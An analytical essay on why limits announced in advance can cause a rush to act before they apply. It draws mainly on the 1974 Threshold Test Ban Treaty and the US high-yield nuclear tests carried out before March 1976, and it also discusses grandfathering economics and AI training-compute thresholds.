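# Lead times, grandfathering and the rush to act before a limit takes effect, from nuclear tests to AI training

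## Why a limit announced in advance can cause a rush

On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) from 31 March 1976. A burst of tests above that limit followed in the twenty-one months between those dates.

A limit announced in advance can cause a rush without anyone breaking a rule. A rush is activity that people bring forward, or undertake only because a limit is coming, to get in before it takes effect. Governments usually announce or sign a limit before the date it starts to apply, called the effective date. The period in between is the lead time. Many limits also exempt whatever already exists, which is called grandfathering. There are sensible reasons for both lead times and grandfathering, but both can reward people who hurry.

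Many such limits are numerical thresholds, such as 150 kilotons. Some thresholds are caps, which forbid the activity above that number. Others are duty thresholds, which allow it but attach obligations such as reporting or risk assessment. One would expect caps to produce bigger rushes, because they take an opportunity away, while duty thresholds only make it more burdensome.

### The dates in the life of a limit

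A treaty can set a start date for a limit years before its entry into force, the day a treaty or law becomes legally binding. Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, sets the limit "beginning March 31, 1976". But Article IV requires ratification, which took until December 1990, so the treaty entered into force more than fourteen years after the stated start date. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each government separately announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit while ratification was pending.

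A nuclear test is an event, so the treaty had no existing stock to exempt. Rules about products and plants often need two more dates. Anything that counts as existing by the cut-off date is exempt from the new rule, and a later date may end the exemption. The European Union's AI Act has both. According to Recital 177, high-risk AI systems already on the market when the Act generally starts to apply come under it only if their design or purpose later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

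| Date | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement or signing | When people learn that a limit is coming | 3 July 1974, for the 150-kiloton limit |
| Cut-off date | What counts as already existing | The AI Act's general date of application, for high-risk systems |
| Effective date | When the limit starts to apply to conduct | 31 March 1976 |
| Entry into force | When the treaty or law becomes legally binding | 11 December 1990 |
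| End of exemption | When exempt things must comply too | 2 August 2030, for public authorities' high-risk systems |

Laws commonly enter into force before their limits apply, the reverse of what happened with the treaty. A cut-off date can be the effective date, the day of the announcement, or a date before the announcement. If the cut-off is still in the future, people have time to act before it.

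### Why rule-makers give notice and spare what exists

Complying with a new rule takes work, and firms cannot do that work until they know what the rule is. Recital 177 of the AI Act justifies the Act's transitional arrangements on the grounds of legal certainty, time for operators to adapt and continuity of use. Treaties take even longer, because a signature subject to ratification does not yet bind a state. As the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That obligation probably does little to prevent a rush when the treaty sets a later date for the limit to apply. A distant date can also make agreement possible, since a party that would refuse a limit starting tomorrow may accept one that starts after it has finished its planned work.

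There are more arguments for grandfathering. The economist Robert Stavins, in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, treats it as the most common form of a wider practice of holding later arrivals to stricter standards than earlier ones. He attributes its appeal to efficiency, fairness and politics. The efficiency argument is that adding a filter to an old power station usually costs more than designing one into a new station. The fairness argument is that the old station's owner invested under the rules in force at the time. Politically, existing owners can lobby against a bill, which the future owners of unbuilt stations mostly can't do.

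Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, also points out that adjusting to a new rule is costly, and that where people complied with the old rule, society gains only the improvement over it. Suppose an old factory's filter already removes 80% of its soot and a new rule demands 90%. Refitting that factory removes another ten percentage points, whereas fitting the same equipment to a factory with no filter removes ninety. This is a good argument for temporarily exempting some old things, but not for open-ended exemptions, which Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, think create bad incentives and cannot be defended as fair.

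### When hurrying pays

Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, two economists, worked out the choice for forest owners in North Carolina. The US Endangered Species Act forbids damage to the habitat of a listed species, so an owner whose old pines attract an endangered woodpecker may lose the right to fell them. An owner who fells the trees before any woodpecker arrives breaks no law. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, compare the expected value of acting early with that of waiting, and the same comparison fits other limits. It needs four quantities:

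- V, the value of acting under the old rule;
- A, the value of the best lawful alternative once the limit applies;
- H, the cost of haste;
- p, the probability that the limit really will apply.

An actor who hurries gets V − H. An actor who waits gets V if the limit never arrives and A if it does, which on average comes to (1 − p)V + pA. Hurrying is the better choice when the first sum exceeds the second, and after V cancels out the condition is

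p × (V − A) > H

Rushing to act before a limit takes effect makes sense if the value of what the limit would take away, multiplied by the probability p that it does so, is greater than what would be lost by rushing. If nobody doubts the limit, p equals 1 and can be left out. There must also be enough lead time to prepare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full-size test is worth 100 to a weapons laboratory, and that running a smaller test under the limit and extrapolating is worth 70. Rushing loses the laboratory 20, through overtime and mistakes that a slower schedule would have caught. If the limit is certain, the laboratory rushes, because losing 20 is better than losing 30. If the test takes eighteen months to prepare, the laboratory can run it within a twenty-one-month lead time but not a twelve-month one. If it sees only an even chance that the limit will ever apply, the expected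 loss from waiting falls to 15, so it does better to wait.

In Lueck and Michael's model, landowners fell more pines when officials get better at finding woodpeckers, because better detection makes restrictions on logging more likely. People have more reason to rush before a limit they expect to hold than before one they expect to collapse. The gain from rushing must also last after the limit takes effect. Driving fast in the week before a speed limit drops brings no lasting gain, but a landowner keeps the money from felled pines, a country keeps the results of a weapon test, and a trained AI model still works.

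List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, studied landowners near Tucson, Arizona, who feared that protection of a rare owl would take away their right to build. They note that an owner who builds early pays extra interest by spending the money sooner, and loses the chance to see where land prices go before committing. In their model, an owner waits until developed land is worth some multiple of the cost of developing it, and the threat of a ban lowers that multiple, much as a higher discount rate would. For example, with invented figures of 2% average growth in values, 10% volatility and 5% interest, the owner waits until the land is worth twice the cost. With an added 4% yearly risk of losing permission, the owner builds at one and a half times the cost.

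That case assumes the limit could come on any day. List and colleagues observe that if landowners know they will lose the right either on one particular day or not at all, none of them acts before the last day. They lose nothing by waiting and might get news. Projects take time, so in practice the last day is the last one on which an actor can start and still finish. A dated limit should therefore concentrate activity near the deadline, while a rumoured one should spread it out.

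The forest owner can ignore what the neighbours do, but a nuclear power or an AI company has to consider its rivals. In the earlier example, the laboratory that sees an even chance of the limit would be 5 worse off hurrying than waiting (15 minus 20). Suppose it has a rival in the same position, and either side loses 10 if the other tests and it does not. If the rival waits, the laboratory still does best to wait. If the rival hurries, the laboratory loses 10 by waiting but only 5 by hurrying, so it hurries too. Both waiting and both hurrying are therefore stable outcomes, although each side is worse off when both hurry. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If being alone in front is also worth 10, hurrying is better whatever the rival does, so both waiting is no longer stable.

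### Moved, added or kept

Most of the activity in a rush before a deadline may have happened anyway. List and colleagues make this point about the landowners in their paper, most of whom were likely to build sooner or later. But an owner who builds before seeing how prices develop may add extra building, on land he would otherwise have left alone. How much harm the moved activity does depends on the comparison. It adds nothing to the total compared with having no limit, but all of it is extra compared with a limit that applied from the day of signing.

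When the activity stays lawful after the deadline, as it does under a duty threshold, later figures can help show whether people mostly shifted their timing or did more than they otherwise would have. A dip after the deadline about as large as the burst before it suggests that they mostly shifted their timing, while a burst with no dip suggests that they did more. This test does not work for a cap, because activity above the cap should fall to zero in either case. A schedule drawn up before anyone expected the limit is then better evidence.

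Grandfathering has a different effect after the limit begins, when owners hold on to exempt things because replacements would have to meet the new standard. A count of activity in the months before the deadline would miss this effect. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, examine New Source Review, a US programme that grew out of the Clean Air Act of 1970 and required costly pollution controls of new coal-fired power plants but not of existing ones. They report that earlier theoretical work had found that such a rule could raise pollution in the short run, since owners may keep old, dirty plants open longer or run them harder. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, calls the exemption for coal plants the most notorious example of over-generous relief.

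### What training compute is

Lawmakers have based AI limits on training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model. An AI model is a very large set of numerical values, and training adjusts those values by exposing the model to data. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model on a set of AI chips, which are processors that do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. A leading project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*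 (2024), so 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 such chips ten weeks. Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a first filter because it roughly tracks a model's abilities and risks and is easy to calculate. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its developer has additional duties to the authorities. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that threshold as in force and a US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP as revoked. Some proposals for international agreements would go further and cap training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set level, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the largest known training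 run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so two of the four caps would prohibit a run of a size that a company has already completed.

A rush in AI training would be hard to recognise because training compute is already growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would become about seventeen times larger over a lead time of twenty-one months, even if no developer rushed.

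Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but perhaps only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. This raises A, the value of the lawful alternative in the decision rule, because a company that can reach the same ability under a cap has less to gain from one last big run before the cap takes effect.

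## How the 1974 treaty came to allow twenty-one months of unlimited testing

American officials asked for a long gap between the signing of the treaty and the date the limit took effect, chiefly to allow time for large tests. But Soviet officials had also thought of a delayed start. In March 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, went to Moscow to prepare a summit between President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet officials brought up a ban on all nuclear tests and, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit, had the idea of making it effective "sometime ahead".

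Kissinger's advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt preferred a threshold, but in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip* they called it "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance". They reported that the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American warheads, all opposed it anyway, partly because they feared it would lead to a full ban. They expected Britain to want a delay as well, because it needed about two more years to finish testing a new warhead, or perhaps less than one if it rushed.

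### The order to test first

In June Nixon accepted a threshold in principle. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) passed on the conditions that the threshold be at least 100 kilotons and that the ban start no earlier than 1 January 1976. Before the two governments had agreed on a limit, Nixon also directed the Commission and the Defense Department to submit, by 19 June, a programme for completing all essential testing above 100 kilotons by 1 January 1976.

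The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a longer delay. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (June 1974), they put the earliest acceptable start at July 1976 and suggested a quota of five tests a year above the threshold for a limited period. They also ruled out a standstill, meaning a promise to hold off while an agreement is under negotiation or waiting to start.

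Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the military side of the Commission, later recalled that the first proposal was for a threshold of 50 kilotons, and that the weapons laboratories concluded this would badly hamper improvements to their designs. A warhead with the same power at half the weight allows a smaller and cheaper missile. Graves credited his side's efforts with raising the threshold to 150 kilotons. He also wanted time for an accelerated programme of tests above 150 kilotons while they were still lawful. "We insisted that we wanted 18 months," he recalled, and the Commission won approval and extra money. Eighteen months from the summer of 1974 runs to the start of 1976, the date in Nixon's order.

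His account of the threshold may be too simple. Roland Timerbaev's *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) gives a version from William Hyland, Kissinger's former deputy, in which the American military wanted 600 kilotons and Kissinger brought the figure down to 200 and then to 150. Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the negotiations, heard this secondhand ten years after the event, but thought it fairly reliable. Whoever was responsible for the threshold, a higher one left the laboratories with fewer tests to hurry through, and a later date gave them more time to do them.

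Soviet weapons officials also tried to protect their large tests. According to Timerbaev, they wanted a sliding scale allowing one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The diplomats dropped the idea because Moscow would not accept the strict monitoring it required and because a treaty permitting megaton tests would have been hard to defend abroad. The delegations wrote the rest of the treaty in about three weeks and left the threshold blank.

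### How two ministers settled on 31 March

Brezhnev accepted a limit of 150 kilotons at the summit and called it a big concession, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of his meeting with Nixon. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, still had to settle the starting date, which they discussed on 1 July 1974, two days before the signing. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day, Gromyko asked for 1 January 1976. He argued that the question was too important on humanitarian grounds to put off for another half year, and that starting on 1 July 1976 would undermine the treaty's authority. Kissinger answered only that January was "too complicated for us".

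In June, Nixon had been willing to accept January as the date. By the summit, the American side was evidently holding out for the later date that the Defense Department and the Commission preferred.

Kissinger and Gromyko settled the date the next day, in a few minutes and with much joking. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from 2 July, Gromyko began again with 1 January. Kissinger called that impossible and suggested 27 May, his birthday. Gromyko offered 1 March, and Kissinger 15 April. Gromyko then proposed 31 March, asked Kissinger not to argue, and offered him some peanuts. Kissinger proposed 15 April once more, with the peanuts, then accepted 31 March.

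Gromyko proposed 31 March 1976, and neither man gave a reason for it beyond compromise. The day falls almost exactly halfway between 1 January and 1 July, so they may have just chosen the midpoint. Timerbaev, who attended the first of the two meetings, recounts how the leaders arrived at the threshold but not how anyone chose the date.

The ministers were bargaining over six months. Both took the first eighteen for granted, and nobody proposed a standstill in either conversation. On 1 July Kissinger said, "From now until the treaty goes into effect, there are no restrictions at all." He was arguing about peaceful explosions and contrasting the unrestricted period with a moratorium he wanted afterwards. Gromyko objected to the moratorium but did not comment on the unrestricted period. His preference for January is weak evidence about Soviet test plans, because that date would still have given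 Soviet laboratories eighteen months to test without limits.

### Paying for the tests

The American plans soon became public. On 17 July a New Zealand newspaper printed *Testing may increase*, an Associated Press report by Hoffman. He wrote that the Commission had reportedly asked for another $89 million that year to speed up testing, and that most Pentagon research specialists were satisfied they could adequately test several important new weapons before the limit began. "We can do what we want to do in that time frame," an official told him. The weapons included a 400-kiloton warhead for the Minuteman missile, about twice as powerful as the one then in use.

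The request that reached Congress in September was smaller. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 16609 AEC Supplemental Appropriations Authorization Bill* (1974) lists $55 million for weapons testing and a separate sum for guarding nuclear materials. The Commission told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress, that it needed several tests above the threshold that financial year. The tests would complete warheads already approved for development, check the reliability of a stockpiled weapon, and explore technology that might matter later.

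The committee backed the request unanimously and added $2.5 million. Its report refers to several "additional and previously unplanned higher yield tests", which is evidence that the coming limit led to new tests and did not merely move planned ones forward. According to the report, the Commission had to delay or cancel a number of smaller tests to keep spending down despite the added ones. Its plan also cut deeply into advanced research at the laboratories, which is why the committee added money. The revised programme was still significantly smaller than the previous year's. Someone counting all American tests could therefore have missed the rush, because large tests were partly replacing small ones.

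Then Senator Edward Kennedy, who opposed accelerated testing, moved to strike the whole $57.5 million. Congress compromised by authorising $22.25 million, about two-fifths of the original request. The Commission told the White House in December that this would cover only the highest-priority weapons programmes that needed tests above 150 kilotons before the deadline. Graves remembered that the programme was difficult to complete but judged it a success overall.

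### The unfinished agreement on peaceful explosions

A second reason for the delay was that the two sides still had to negotiate a separate agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions. Both countries had used such explosions for civil engineering, and the Soviet Union still had ambitious plans to dig canals, release oil and gas, and hollow out underground storage with them. The device is essentially the same as a weapon, so a country could test a warhead above the threshold and claim it was digging a canal. In June Nixon had wanted the same threshold to cover both kinds of explosion, but Soviet negotiators would not accept that yet. According to Timerbaev, their programme was still expanding, while the Americans had carried out their last peaceful explosion in 1973. Article III of the treaty therefore left peaceful explosions to the separate agreement.

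Most of the conversation on 1 July was about this gap. Kissinger wanted either to make the treaty depend on the second agreement or to have a moratorium on large peaceful explosions until the two sides reached that agreement. Gromyko feared that under either arrangement the Americans could block the Soviet programme by dragging out the talks. Kissinger estimated that the Soviet Union had carried out only four peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons in the previous three years, but Gromyko said the principle was what mattered. They settled on a text with no formal link between the agreements. Kissinger warned, however, that the United States would not ratify the treaty without the second agreement, and Gromyko asked what use the treaty was in that case.

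Kissinger replied, in effect, that they had time. He mentioned more than once that there was a year and a half to work out the second agreement, and said he wanted it done before the limit began. The lead time therefore helped the diplomats too. But I don't think the peaceful-explosions problem prompted the American demand for delay. In his June memorandum, Nixon tied the start date to the test programme, and Graves explained the eighteen months in the same way. The unfinished agreement mainly explains why ratification had to wait.

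The talks began in October 1974 and overran the deadline. Brezhnev and President Ford signed the second treaty on 28 May 1976, two months after the limit on weapons tests was due to start. The treaty set the same 150-kiloton limit for any individual peaceful explosion.

### A limit without a treaty in force

The treaty's limit had an effective date of 31 March 1976, which people often mistake for the day the treaty entered into force. Officials at the time made this an easy mistake. In the broadcast printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the signing, Nixon said the treaty would bar larger tests after that date but didn't mention ratification. The department was more exact that summer in its *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*, which told American diplomats that the treaty, "when ratified", would ban such tests with effect from that date.

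When the limit was due to take effect, Ford had not yet sent the treaty to the Senate. The White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976) explained that he was waiting for the agreement on peaceful explosions, which he hoped to have within weeks. The White House expected that neither side would test above 150 kilotons, but said only that it had "no plans" to do so itself for the immediate future, which was much weaker than a promise. The Soviet government offered to halt such tests if the United States did the same. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5117 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1976), the American statement came out a day earlier, but *Pravda* printed the Soviet one first, so the United States seemed to be responding to the Soviet Union.

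On 5 August 1976, after Ford had submitted both treaties to the Senate, American officials privately gave the Soviet ambassador a note containing a firmer commitment. The note, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 196181 From the Department of State*, committed the United States to keep observing the limits until the treaties entered into force, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same. In it, American officials also raised the first doubts about compliance, saying early data suggested that two Soviet tests in July might have exceeded 150 kilotons.

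Doubts about compliance helped keep the treaty out of force for another fourteen years. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from their seismic waves, and an explosion in the hard rock of the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan produced a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada. By Timerbaev's count, the United States sent thirteen inquiries about possible breaches between 1976 and 1985, and the Soviet Union sent eight. At least at first, American officials did not conclude that the Soviet Union was cheating. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977), Under Secretary of State Philip Habib testified that the weight of the evidence pointed to Soviet compliance over the previous fifteen months, though he could not be certain about tests close to the limit.

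The Senate still would not approve the treaties without better checks. In June 1990 the two governments signed new protocols that let inspectors visit test sites and measure an explosion's shock wave at close range. Both treaties entered into force that December. Until then, the 150-kiloton limit had depended on each government's statement that it would comply and its expectation that the other would too.

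### Was the delay worth it?

One reading is that there would have been no treaty without the lead time. The agencies that would have to live with the limit disliked it, and their testimony could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, where ratification takes a two-thirds vote. Eighteen months of testing gave them a reason to go along. Department of Defense papers show that the Joint Chiefs sought a similar bargain in 1977, asking for any full test ban to start late enough to finish tests of key systems. In exchange for the delay, the treaty secured a limit that both governments undertook to observe from 1976, even without ratification.

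The opposing view is that the delay helped make the treaty meaningless. The Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for a complete ban, called the treaty "a sham" in September 1974 (FAS 1974). It objected that the threshold was ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, that even this limit would not begin until 1976, and that the treaty left the question of peaceful nuclear explosions unresolved. The Federation blamed a weakened Nixon administration that wanted a quick success at the summit and could not bring its own departments into line. It urged the Senate to reject the treaty and send the negotiators back.

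FAS went too far when it wrote that the threshold mostly prevented tests that neither side intended to conduct. Timerbaev cites 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1969 to 1973, and a press count of seven American ones, which makes about five a year between them. The Commission would not have asked for $55 million to hurry through tests it had no use for. The limit threatened tests the laboratories wanted, and the lead time let them carry out a good part of these first. That made the treaty easier for them to accept but also less of a restraint.

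I think the agencies' opposition justifies some delay, but not twenty-one months with no restriction on large tests. The Soviet side was asking for an earlier start, so the last three months won no concession from Moscow. In June Nixon had thought the essential American tests could be finished by January. If Graves was right that the programme succeeded on less than half the money requested, the original plan probably included tests the laboratories could do without. A cap on the number of high-yield tests during the lead time might have kept the most important ones and stopped the rest. According to FAS, 37 senators had already urged the administration to seek at least a quota on tests that would fall to zero over time.

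## The tests carried out before 31 March 1976

The United States announced no nuclear test of 200 kilotons or more in the ten months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty, then carried out twelve in the next ten months. The last two took place on the same day, two weeks before the limit was due to apply. The dates come from the official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States Nuclear Tests* (1993), which gives the size of most tests only as a range.

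| Test | Date | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Tybo | 14 May 1975 | 200–1,000 |
| Mast | 19 June 1975 | 200–1,000 |
| Camembert | 26 June 1975 | 200–1,000 |
| Kasseri | 28 October 1975 | 200–1,000 |
| Inlet | 20 November 1975 | 200–1,000 |
| Muenster | 3 January 1976 | 200–1,000 |
| Fontina | 12 February 1976 | 200–1,000 |
| Cheshire | 14 February 1976 | 200–500 |
| Estuary | 9 March 1976 | 200–500 |
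| Colby | 14 March 1976 | 500–1,000 |
| Pool | 17 March 1976 | 200–500 |
| Strait | 17 March 1976 | 200–500 |

All twelve were weapons-development tests in deep shafts at the Nevada Test Site. Together they released between 2.7 and 10 megatons. By comparison, only one of 22 announced tests from late November 1971 to June 1974, Almendro in June 1973, reached 200 kilotons.

The list does not show exactly how many tests were high-yield, meaning above 150 kilotons, because one of its ranges runs from 20 to 200 kilotons. Twelve more tests in the lead time fall in that range, and any of them may have exceeded 150 kilotons, so the true number is between twelve and twenty-four. The list also omits tests that were still secret in May 1993. *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) reports that the government disclosed 204 of these that December. Outside researchers had already detected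 111 of them, by seismic monitoring and other means, so they would probably have noticed a secret explosion above 200 kilotons.

The tests came faster as the deadline approached. Five of the twelve took place in 1975 and seven between 3 January and 17 March 1976, including four within nine days. One would expect this pattern before a limit with a known date. Under the January deadline that Gromyko had wanted, the laboratories would have had to run those seven tests sooner or drop them.

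### How much of the burst the treaty caused

The United States had often tested large weapons before, so some of the twelve tests might have taken place without any treaty. The U.S. Department of Energy lists nine tests in the same class from January 1968 to November 1971, including two for which it gives only an upper limit. Several reached a megaton or more. Over a longer period, the quiet years from 1972 to 1974 look unusual, and the return to large tests may have had nothing to do with a treaty.

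But even the earlier pace was much slower than that of 1975 and 1976. At the rate of 1968 to 1971, there would have been about four large tests in twenty-one months, and at the rate of the two and a half years before the signing, one at most. The treaty would then account for roughly eight to eleven of the twelve tests. Eight is probably too low, because three of the nine earlier tests served purposes that were unlikely to recur. Two were for seismic calibration, and the largest, Cannikin, tested the warhead of the Spartan missile, which was meant to shoot down other missiles.

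The documents from 1974 also suggest that the treaty was the cause. Nixon had ordered a programme of tests to be carried out before the limit took effect, and the congressional committee that approved the money described some of them as previously unplanned. The ten quiet months at the start are also consistent with this explanation, because Congress settled on the extra money only towards the end of 1974, and a large test needs a deep shaft and months of preparation.

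At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings in 1977, Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, testified that his staff had developed several high-yield weapons in an intensive programme and had "compressed a normal development time of four years into two years". He added that they could not have developed these weapons under the treaty.

Alfred Starbird, who ran the weapons programme at the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's work, was more guarded. When Senator Claiborne Pell asked him about the accelerated programme, he objected to the word "accelerated", at least if it meant "a lot of additional tests". He said the laboratories had concentrated on goals that would meet needs the Defense Department foresaw or thought possible over the next few years.

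The budget gives Starbird some support. The government spent $161 million on testing in the financial year before the signing, then $180 million and $208 million in the next two. Prices were rising by around 10% a year, so the real increase was modest, and spending rose again to an estimated $221 million in the year after the deadline. Large tests were most likely replacing small ones, as the congressional committee had reported in 1974. He could therefore be right that there were not many extra tests overall, although there were certainly many extra large ones.

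It is harder to tell how many of the large tests were additional and how many were only moved forward. Livermore fitted four years of testing into two, which suggests that it would have tested some of these weapons anyway by about 1978. Starbird described some of the needs as only "possible", which suggests that other tests were insurance, and that the laboratories might never have carried them out if they could have waited to see whether anyone wanted the weapons.

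Smaller tests also slowed after the deadline. The United States announced fourteen tests of all sizes between late October 1975 and 17 March 1976, but only three in the following eight months. The treaty did not require this lull, since it still allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons. Crews and prepared shafts may have run short after the rush, although secret tests could account for part of the drop.

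Britain appears not to have tested between the signing and the deadline, although Kissinger's advisers had expected it to want time for its own tests. The official list includes a joint American and British test in May 1974, before the signing, and another in August 1976, under the new limit, but none in between.

### What the American tests achieved

The official list does not match tests to warheads, and Starbird told the senators that a breakdown by type of weapon was classified. Newspapers had mentioned a new Minuteman warhead in 1974. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, wrote in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) that a main aim of the accelerated programme was to find higher-yield warheads that could destroy protected Soviet targets. It complained that two missiles then in development, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident II,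 had to use older designs because the laboratories had tested those at full yield before the limit took effect.

In 1977 David McGiffert, an assistant secretary of defense who supported the treaty, described much the same thing as an advantage. He testified that the United States had tested "some preliminary designs for larger weapons" before the deadline, and that with those designs and the tests that were still lawful, it could supply warheads for the missiles and aircraft then under consideration.

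His word "preliminary" matters because a warhead normally goes through two rounds of nuclear tests. Designers first check a basic concept with calculations, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and some nuclear tests. If the concept works and the Defense Department wants it, they adapt it to the weight, shape and safety requirements of a particular missile. Starbird explained that these changes can affect how the device performs, so the laboratories usually run at least one more test of the finished version at close to full yield. Laboratories in a rush can get a design through the first round before its missile has been built, but they have to wait for the missile before starting the second.

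The programme left some work undone. The Heritage Foundation objected that the warheads for MX and Trident II could never be tested at full yield in the form in which they would enter service. Starbird called the series generally successful, but said that some devices had failed and that the laboratories had not had time to finish all the work they wanted to do. One device, Peninsula, was never tested. It was damaged while crews were placing it underground on 23 October 1975, and a nearby explosion destroyed it four years later. The official list does not give its intended yield, so it may not have been part of the rush, but accidents of this kind are to be expected when people work to a deadline.

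### The Soviet tests

The Soviet Union carried out its largest tests on Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reconstructs the site's history, mainly from Russian publications. Twenty underground tests there released 23.77 megatons before 31 March 1976, and nineteen released 1.94 megatons after that date. The average yield fell from 1.19 megatons to about 0.1 megatons.

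The drop shows that the limit made a difference, but not that anyone had hurried to beat it. The two largest tests took place on 12 September and 27 October 1973, months before Kissinger's trip to Moscow in March 1974. They released about 4.2 and 3.5 megatons, nearly a third of the total for all twenty. The September test also needed a tunnel more than a kilometre long with a 500-metre shaft below it, so planning must have begun well before the explosion. Soviet laboratories were evidently testing very large weapons for reasons unrelated to the limit.

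Evidence of a rush would have to come from the tests after July 1974. Most tests on Novaya Zemlya took place between August and November, before ice closed the sea routes, so the lead time covered only two testing seasons there. The numbering that Khalturin and colleagues use implies two tests in 1974 and four in 1975, at a site where one or two a year was usual. Two of the 1975 tests took place at the same time, in shafts 22 kilometres apart. Another, on 23 August, set off eight devices almost at once, a number matched at the site only by its last test, in 1990.

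It is less clear whether the largest explosions became more frequent. Khalturin and colleagues count eleven underground tests of about a megaton or more between 1966 and 1975, three of them in the southern part of the site. One of those three took place in October 1973, and the other two must fall in the lead time, because the only other southern tests before the signing were a probable failure and an explosion of about 120 kilotons. Up to three of the northern tests may also belong to the lead time. There were therefore two to five megaton-size tests in two seasons, compared with six to nine in the eight years before. The yearly rate was somewhere between no higher than before and more than three times as high.

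Soviet laboratories could also have rushed to test at their other main site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where 340 of the country's 496 underground tests took place. But by 2005 Russia had officially published yields for only 22 of those 340. Any count of high-yield tests there in 1974–76 would therefore have to rely largely on estimates from seismic waves, the same kind of estimate that the two governments argued over for years after the limit began.

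The evidence that the United States hurried to test before the limit took effect includes orders, budgets and testimony, as well as the number of tests. For the Soviet Union, there is little evidence besides the number of tests, which suggests some hurry in 1975 but does not prove it.

The Arctic ice may also help explain why Gromyko was content with an earlier date. The Novaya Zemlya season was normally over by the end of November, so moving the deadline from 1 January to 31 March 1976 gave the Soviet Union almost no extra time to test there. The Americans, who could test in Nevada all winter, carried out more than half of their large tests in those three months.

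### How far the rush weakened the limit

The limit did little to constrain the American armed forces in its first years. Starbird told the senators that the laboratories could meet the Defense Department's stated requirements, and keep the existing large weapons reliable, for the treaty's initial term of five years. The stock of tested designs was one reason for this.

The laboratories could also go on developing warheads above 150 kilotons without exploding them at full strength. The government told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in written answers that the laboratories tested such warheads with diluted or substitute fuel, which kept the explosion under the limit. A special panel reviewed any test that had to exceed 125 kilotons. Testing at reduced strength was a fairly good lawful alternative, but not a complete one, because designers still had to extrapolate from the weaker explosion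 to the real weapon. Batzel warned that small design changes had sometimes led to unexpectedly large consequences.

The benefits of the rush would also fade. Harold Agnew, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, pointed out that future large warheads would have to be ones that designers had already developed. A new missile that needed a different warhead would have to carry extra weight or bulk, or use more nuclear material. The warheads would age as their materials corroded. Batzel expected the laboratories would eventually have to rebuild some of them, perhaps without the original materials or designers.

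He also said that, with no prospect of a test, scientists at the laboratory would stop thinking about new ideas for large weapons. That is a substantial restriction on an arms race, and no amount of testing before the deadline could remove it. The rush seems to have delayed much of the limit's effect by some years but not prevented it.

### The Soviet lead in large warheads

Critics on the left thought the limit was too weak, while those on the right thought it was dangerous because it froze a Soviet advantage. According to the Heritage Foundation, the United States had chosen in the 1960s to build small missiles with small warheads, which lacked the combination of yield and accuracy needed to destroy protected military targets. The Soviet Union had built larger ones. The foundation argued that a ban on large tests would stop the United States from catching up, while the Soviet Union kept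 what it had already tested.

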